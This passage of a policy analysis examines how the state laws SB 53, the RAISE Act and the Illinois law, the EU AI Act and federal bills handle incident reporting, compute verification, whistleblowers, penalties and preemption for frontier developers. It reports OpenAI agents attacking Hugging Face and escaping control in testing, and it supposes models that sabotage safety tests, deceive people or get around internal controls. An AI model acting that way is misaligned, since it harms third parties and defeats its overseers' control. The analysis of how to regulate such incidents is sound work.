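New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines would not have helped, because both states define an incident the same way. New York's original RAISE Act, which legislators have since replaced, came closer to covering the attack. Its list of incidents included models acting on their own without a user's request, but it also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

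### Proposals to extend SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for possible serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that the models could not get around internal controls.

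OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, and the definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But a developer would not have to report a model that sabotaged the developer's own safety tests, because the sabotage would affect no third party.

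The focus on third parties would particularly affect hyperscalers, because they may run their own experimental models in the same data centers that hold their cloud customers' data. An incident could count if a model got into a customer's files, even if the model never left the company's infrastructure, but it would not count if the model reached only the hyperscaler's own files.

Extending the law to models in training would also not be enough by itself. SB 53's definition of an incident already does not distinguish between released and unreleased models. In the state's view, the attack fell outside the law because it did not meet the definition's other requirements. OpenAI's lower threshold for harm would therefore matter more than the reference to training.

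State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong but his work on it was not finished. By September he was more critical of the compromise behind it, telling Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and that the people who had dismissed its risks as science fiction had been wrong.

Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI. They want developers to report unexpected behavior, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed. They would also give officials the power to update the list and investigate.

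OES is more cautious, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern is reasonable, because a small office could struggle to find the serious cases among hundreds of minor ones. Governor Newsom's office answered criticism of the law by saying that he had signed it and that California could update it as threats changed. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, argued that the federal government should regulate these risks instead.

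Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that wider reporting has other drawbacks. A short deadline can take staff away from containing an incident, and reports may contain trade secrets. A badly designed duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice with details later, and routine reports at fixed intervals for less urgent matters. They would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by skipping the assessments.

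These measures would address much of the objection about workload, but they would not show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did, and SB 53 did not require reports of those either. KQED noted in July that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind and others did not prove they had had no incidents.

No amendment to extend SB 53 to models in training appears to have been introduced by December 5, 2026. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's session ended, and the next session opens on December 7. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reports that Wiener won a seat in the US House in November, so another legislator will probably have to lead any attempt to change the law. By early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the attack, according to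 Mission Local.

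## Who can check what a developer reports, and what happens if it is wrong?

The European Commission can demand a developer's records, test its models and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. American states have weaker powers. California and New York rely mostly on what developers send them, Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in all three. Officials can check what a start-up reports against the records of the company that rents it computers. When Google trains on its own machines, they have to rely on Google's own records, its staff and indirect signs such as electricity use.

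### What officials can demand

Since August 2, 2026, Article 91 of the AI Act has let the Commission require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. In a dispute over training compute, that could include chip inventories, electricity bills and logs of which jobs ran on which machines.

If the documents are not enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer must give them access, which can include source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

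Testing a model reveals its abilities but not how much compute went into it. An evaluator who had the weights could count the parameters, but would still need the developer's logs to find out how many tokens the model was trained on. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entering a data center.

So far, the Commission has mainly asked developers questions, in August and in November. It does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a developer.

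In California, the Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives developers' reports under SB 53, and the attorney general enforces the law and can subpoena records. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior. The attorney general's office is hiring more people with AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Journalists and researchers cannot get the reports through records requests, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from the state's public records law, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains.

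One of the audit laws that California passed in September, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may perform the audits it covers, according to Xinhua. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. SB 53 does not require an audit, so the registry alone will not require hyperscalers to be audited.

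New York's new office can make rules, but the RAISE Act does not appear to let it inspect a data center or test a model. The state's attorney general has a general power to subpoena businesses suspected of persistently breaking the law. In Illinois, the outside auditor will do much of the checking.

### Evidence of a run on the company's own machines

Suppose Google uses the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40% utilization, to train a general-purpose model for the European market. The run takes about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and Google does not notify the Commission. Outsiders would have several kinds of evidence to work with:

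| Evidence | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Google has enough chips for the run | Whether it used them for this |
| Power use | One site ran near full load for three months | Which model it trained, if any |
| Satellite images | A site's size and when it was finished | What the computers were doing |
| Public compute estimates | A released model probably passed the threshold | Anything about a model nobody outside has seen |
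| Outside evaluators | The model has a dangerous ability | How much compute Google used |
| Staff | Potentially any of these things | Nothing, unless someone with the facts comes forward |

Chip purchases are the weakest evidence when a company is this large, because the run would need only about 5% of the computing power in the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, going by Epoch AI's estimate.

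Power use is more informative. The chips would draw about 70 megawatts and the whole site perhaps 140, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A monthly total would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions, but a detailed record might. In training, the chips work in step, so demand stays high day and night and can drop sharply when they all pause. Demand from a chatbot tends to rise and fall with the number of people using it through the day. The electricity company may have such a record, but outsiders usually don't. Google could also smooth out the swings with batteries.

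Satellite images can rule out a training run more easily than they can prove one. Epoch estimates the capacity of large data centers partly from the cooling equipment visible from above. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 7,000 of these chips, which would need more than a year to perform 10^26 operations. A 140-megawatt site could perform them in a month, but the images would not show whether it had. Google could also split the run between sites.

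If Google released the model, researchers could estimate its compute from its scores on standard tests. Epoch's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size would put the figure at 1.4 × 10^26 or 6.8 × 10^26. Even the lower figure is 14 times the EU threshold, so the Commission would have good grounds to ask Google for its records. However, the method does not cover reasoning models or unreleased models.

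Outside evaluators get much closer to the model, but the developer normally has to invite them. They could find an ability that Google had missed or played down. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 does not protect evaluation firms from retaliation if they report a problem or help a government investigation. Google could retaliate by refusing to let such a firm test its next model.

### What a supplier's records add

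If a start-up had rented the same chips, its supplier would have billed it for 216 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 7.7 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the start-up told California that its model had used only 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, the chips would have to have averaged 12% of their peak speed for the report to be true. That is low for a large training run, so an investigator who had the bill would have reason to question the report.

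The start-up could plausibly answer that it had spent most of the time on experiments, since most research computing goes into them. The bill therefore sets only an upper limit on the compute. It is still useful because it comes from another company, which usually has no reason to falsify it. That is less true if the supplier is also a major investor in the developer, as Amazon is in Anthropic.

An investigator could also demand Google's own records, but would first have to suspect that the run existed, and would have no second set of records to compare them with.

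### Staff who report wrongdoing

Employees are the best source of evidence about a hyperscaler's own training runs. Hundreds of them may know that a run took place, and some will know what the safety tests found.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the Act also requires an internal channel that lets employees report anonymously and receive monthly updates. Officers and directors get a quarterly summary unless they are implicated.

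An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for a court order and recover legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The law's main weakness is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester at Google would normally qualify, but an engineer who assigns chips to training runs probably would not, even though that engineer would know more about the compute. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, but it would not help much here. SB 53 doesn't require a company to report a training run, so keeping one secret doesn't violate it.

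Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections shortly before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the definition of catastrophic risk is hard to meet. An employee worried about a danger that might kill 20 people would have to show that the company had broken the Act, or rely on other laws.

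Illinois protects whistleblowers too, but New York's Act does not. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026. It is broader than SB 53, covering contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers. But it applies through EU countries' employment laws, so it may do little for an engineer in California, where much of Google's AI staff works.

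### The penalties

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces California's penalty clause. A large frontier developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement the law prohibits, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

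New York and Illinois raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for later violations, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a developer gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request, or refuses access to a model.

Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025. Set against that figure, the maximum penalties look like this:

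| Jurisdiction | Maximum penalty | Time Alphabet takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of revenue, or about $12 billion | 11 days |
| California | $1 million per violation | 80 seconds |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | 80 seconds, then 4 minutes |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | 80 seconds, then 4 minutes |

California's clause does not define what counts as one violation. If Google skipped a promised test on five models, the state could argue that the company had broken the law five times, but the penalties would still total only $5 million.

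Earlier versions of both older state laws set higher maximum penalties. Late amendments cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature analysis. New York's bill of June 2025 would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The New York and Illinois laws expressly bar members of the public from suing to enforce them. SB 53 has no such express bar, Wilson Sonsini observes, but only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under it.

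### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to be rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

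OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the wording of its framework ambiguous. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model, and said its tests had not found that the model had this ability. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on indirect tests.

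The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

Ambiguity in OpenAI's framework would help the company more against a charge of making false statements about compliance than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. SB 53's good-faith exception covers the first charge but not the second, so for the second a court would have to decide what the framework required. If it required the safeguards, an explanation in the safety report for the same model would hardly have removed the duty.

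The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

OpenAI had published both a fairly specific promise and a report on the model, so the Midas Project could compare the two and make its accusation. The same method works equally well on a hyperscaler, but only if the company's framework is specific enough for a report to contradict it. Comparing documents would not reveal that a company had reported a safety test it never ran.

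### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has sued OpenAI over a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16, 2026, two months after announcing an investigation, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

SB 53 does not appear to be a separate ground for suit in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The caption cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The introduction does not mention SB 53 either.

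SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over a business practice that violates another law. Two of the state's allegations, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it failed to follow its own internal policies, resemble conduct that SB 53 prohibits. But OES had already decided that the attack did not meet the threshold for an incident report, which would complicate a claim under the Act's incident-reporting provisions.

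The older laws have practical advantages for the state. They do not require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They apply regardless of training compute, so California could use them against Amazon even if none of its Nova models has passed 10^26 operations. They may also allow much larger penalties. The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, but courts sometimes count each person a company misled as a separate violation. For a million users, that would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion, though a judge could award far less.

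The complaint also says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

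OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later. If a hyperscaler's model broke into the company's own systems, there might be no outside victim to report the breach.

### Whether self-reporting can be trusted

Critics of self-reporting argue that officials cannot verify a developer's claims without an independent record. The developer decides which tests to run, how to interpret the results and how much of them to publish. The OpenAI case supports this argument, since the state says it struggled to get a full account even though it had subpoenas and knew about the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive responded to the attack by calling for AI companies to be legally required to disclose hacks by their agents.

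Defenders reply that lying is risky. Anyone who worked on a large training run or a major safety test might recognize a false claim about it and go to the attorney general or a newspaper. The company would also have to keep its internal logs, answers to officials and public documents consistent. For Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, which are publicly traded, a false statement that mattered to investors could bring securities lawsuits that cost far more than a $1 million fine.

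This reply is fairly convincing for plain factual claims. If Google falsely stated publicly that it had tested a model for bioweapons knowledge, its testing team would know, and SB 53 protects them if they report it. The reply is much less convincing for questions of judgment, such as whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods. Two honest experts might disagree about that, and the good-faith exception protects a company that chooses the more convenient answer.

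A ban on false statements doesn't help when a company has made no statement, and California doesn't require hyperscalers to report how much compute they used to train a model. A whistleblower could reveal the figure, but the law gives the least protection to the people most likely to know it.

Even OpenAI wants more than self-reporting. Its article *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists independent audits among the core elements that state laws should share, and praises Illinois for requiring them. Under California's "trust but verify" approach, the law relies on developers' reports, but the state's means of checking them are still mostly subpoenas and volunteers.

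For a company that trains on its own machines, a record that someone else had examined before any dispute would be the most useful addition. The US once planned to collect reports on computing clusters, which would have given officials a list of sites to ask about. An Illinois auditor could go further by comparing a sample of a hyperscaler's job logs with its electricity bills and looking for large runs missing from the company's list of frontier models. The Illinois law does not mention either record, so the first audits in 2028 may depend on how hard the auditor is willing to press a paying client.

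## Could federal law or the courts displace the state duties?

Congress could override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but it had not done so by December 5, 2026. President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws by executive order, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The bigger threat is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would replace most of the state duties with federal ones but has not left committee. Courts could also strike down some duties as compelled speech, and xAI is making that argument against another California law.

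### Why an executive order is not enough

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing a ban on certain state laws into a statute, or by implication, for instance when a company cannot obey a state law without breaking a federal one.

The Supremacy Clause does not mention presidential orders. A president can direct federal agencies, but needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts reconsider a death sentence, even to comply with an international court's ruling. Similarly, agencies can preempt state law only with authority from Congress.

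The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) makes this argument about AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

### The order of December 2025

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state rules.

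Commerce's list was to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are obvious candidates because most of their duties are disclosure duties. The order has not changed what either law requires. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three laws.

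The order imposes no duties on developers or compute providers. If the task force persuaded a court to block SB 53, no federal duty would replace the law's requirements for a hyperscaler training on its own machines.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It used the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), their $500 million revenue test for large developers. The draft would have required those developers to publish a safety framework that also covered internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

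The lead agency would have been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from its current $15 million. Large developers would have had to undergo audits and hire a CAISI-licensed organization to assess whether their frameworks reduced catastrophic risk enough.

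These duties fell on developers, and the sponsors' explanation mentions none for compute providers. The duties would have covered Google when it trained on its own machines, as the state laws do.

In return, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, but Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could preempt all three.

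### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on July 23. Its text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold but gives most of CAISI's role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It has three tiers of developer, based on revenue and spending over the previous three years:

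| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on new models and incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a framework; register; yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

Google would almost certainly be in the top tier. Amazon and Microsoft probably would be too, if they trained a model above the threshold.

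The spending test would be harder to apply to a hyperscaler than to a start-up with a cloud bill. It counts spending "attributable" to AI development, so Microsoft would have to divide the cost of a data center among its own training, its products and its cloud customers. How a company this large divided its costs would rarely change its tier, but regulators would be relying on the company's own accounts.

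The bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over the model, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The licensed verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, while an Illinois auditor will mainly check whether the company followed its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a hyperscaler that went a year without a framework could owe up to $365 million.

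The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally. Verifiers would have to assess the risks of that use and would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems. They could ask for the job logs of a training run in Google's own data center. But the bill's reporting section does not require a developer to announce a run or disclose how much compute it used.

The bill also does not require compute providers to report anything, but it could bind one in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer, which could include a cloud company that kept running a start-up's suspended model.

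### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for preemption.

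California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", as the bill uses the word, because they have applied since January 2026. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, and a court would probably give weight to the bill's evident purpose of setting one national standard.

SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive, since retaliation is not one of the three subjects. A future state law requiring companies to report large computing clusters, as the 2024 federal proposal would have done, might also survive. A hyperscaler could object that it is also a developer and that describing a training cluster reveals something about its training. But a report limited to a cluster's location and speed would not describe any model or how the company manages its risks.

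A more immediate problem is that the bill, as written, could end California's framework duty months before the federal one begins. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor.

Supporters of state regulation generally prefer the new bill to the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI auditing institute AVERI praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions but called for further improvements.

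### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed disaster would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

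*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would not need a license.

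Press accounts describe duties for developers and evaluators but none for compute providers. The evaluations concern the developer and its models, so they would presumably apply to a hyperscaler that trains models on its own machines.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The first criticism is easier to support, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the decision later. The second depends on how much power the government has today, which is unsettled.

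Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's already published ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept. That signal matters more for the state laws than whether Anthropic's version passes.

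### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Measure | Who has duties | Hyperscaler's own training | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Federal agencies | No duty | Lawsuits and funding pressure | Issued; state laws still apply |
| Great American AI Act | Developers; verifiers | Covered above 10^26 | Three-year bar on development rules | Draft; frontier part became H.R. 9925 |
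| FRONTIER Act | Developers; verifiers | Covered above 10^26 | Bar on three subjects, with no end date | In House committees |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers; evaluators | Apparently covered | Overrides some laws | Under revision; not introduced |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees on July 23. No later bill appears to have superseded it. If the Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

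### When a state accepts federal incident reports

California and New York have also planned for federal incident reporting that does not preempt their own. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services (OES) can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that tells OES it will follow the federal standard can then meet the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks SB 53.

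New York's clause works much the same way. In both states, the developer must still publish its framework and send summaries of risk from internal use. Illinois would accept only a federal law with equivalent audits.

California's clause does not require the federal system to send reports to California. If a Google model caused an incident during internal use, Google could report it to the federal government alone, and OES might never see the details. The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports.

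OES does not appear to have designated any federal standard. Even if the White House's October demand that AI companies disclose incidents counted as a guidance document, it would be a poor candidate for designation unless the administration added deadlines and definitions comparable to California's.

### xAI's challenge to compelled disclosure

The lawsuit most relevant to SB 53 concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which has no compute threshold. Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

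xAI sued the state's attorney general in federal court in late 2025. As Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains, the company argues that its choice of datasets is valuable because competitors do not know it. The complaint calls AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and makes claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and the Fifth requires compensation when the government takes private property, which can include trade secrets.

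The district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The refusal did not settle whether the law is valid. No court appears to have struck the law down since.

xAI's trade-secret argument would be much weaker against SB 53. That law lets a developer redact trade secrets from its published documents and keeps its reports to the state confidential. AB 2013 has no similar redaction clause. SB 53 also lets the company choose how much technical detail to put in its framework.

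The free speech argument could apply better to the state duties. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of laws that force a company to give opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its assessment of whether its model poses a catastrophic risk is also an opinion on a disputed subject.

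California could reasonably answer that SB 53 concerns the safety of a commercial product, and that the developer sets its own risk thresholds instead of adopting the state's view. But some of the required material involves judgment, so a broad win for xAI could endanger the requirements to publish frameworks and risk assessments. Confidential incident reports and the summaries of internal risk look more like ordinary regulatory filings and would be easier to defend.

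Companies could also argue that states may not regulate interstate commerce so heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law on how pigs are confined, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. That decision makes it harder to challenge SB 53 merely because Google trains a model in Iowa.

### One national rule or several state laws

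The White House's legislative framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On that view, states should not regulate it at all. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte gives the more practical reason of preventing a patchwork of state rules.

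The patchwork argument is not very persuasive for the three existing frontier laws. They share most of their definitions, and a company that meets the shortest incident-reporting deadline meets all three. Filing a few extra forms is a trivial burden for Google or Amazon. The argument would be stronger if more states passed laws with different tests or audits.

National security is a better reason for a federal rule. Federal agencies can compare a developer's claims with classified information, which a state emergency office generally cannot do. Federal agencies could also act on a warning about an unreleased model.

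Opponents of preemption doubt that Congress would keep a federal law up to date. Congress has often left technology regulation to the states, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. CSIS describes states as places to test rules before the federal government adopts them.

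Some supporters of a national law want to keep the state laws until one passes. In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). LawAI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It recommended narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

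That order makes sense for hyperscalers in particular. The FRONTIER Act would give the government more insight into their internal models than the state laws do, so replacing those laws with it could be an improvement. But preemption should begin only when the federal duties do. Otherwise, until those duties began, Google could train and use a frontier model in its own data center without having to maintain a safety framework under any American law.
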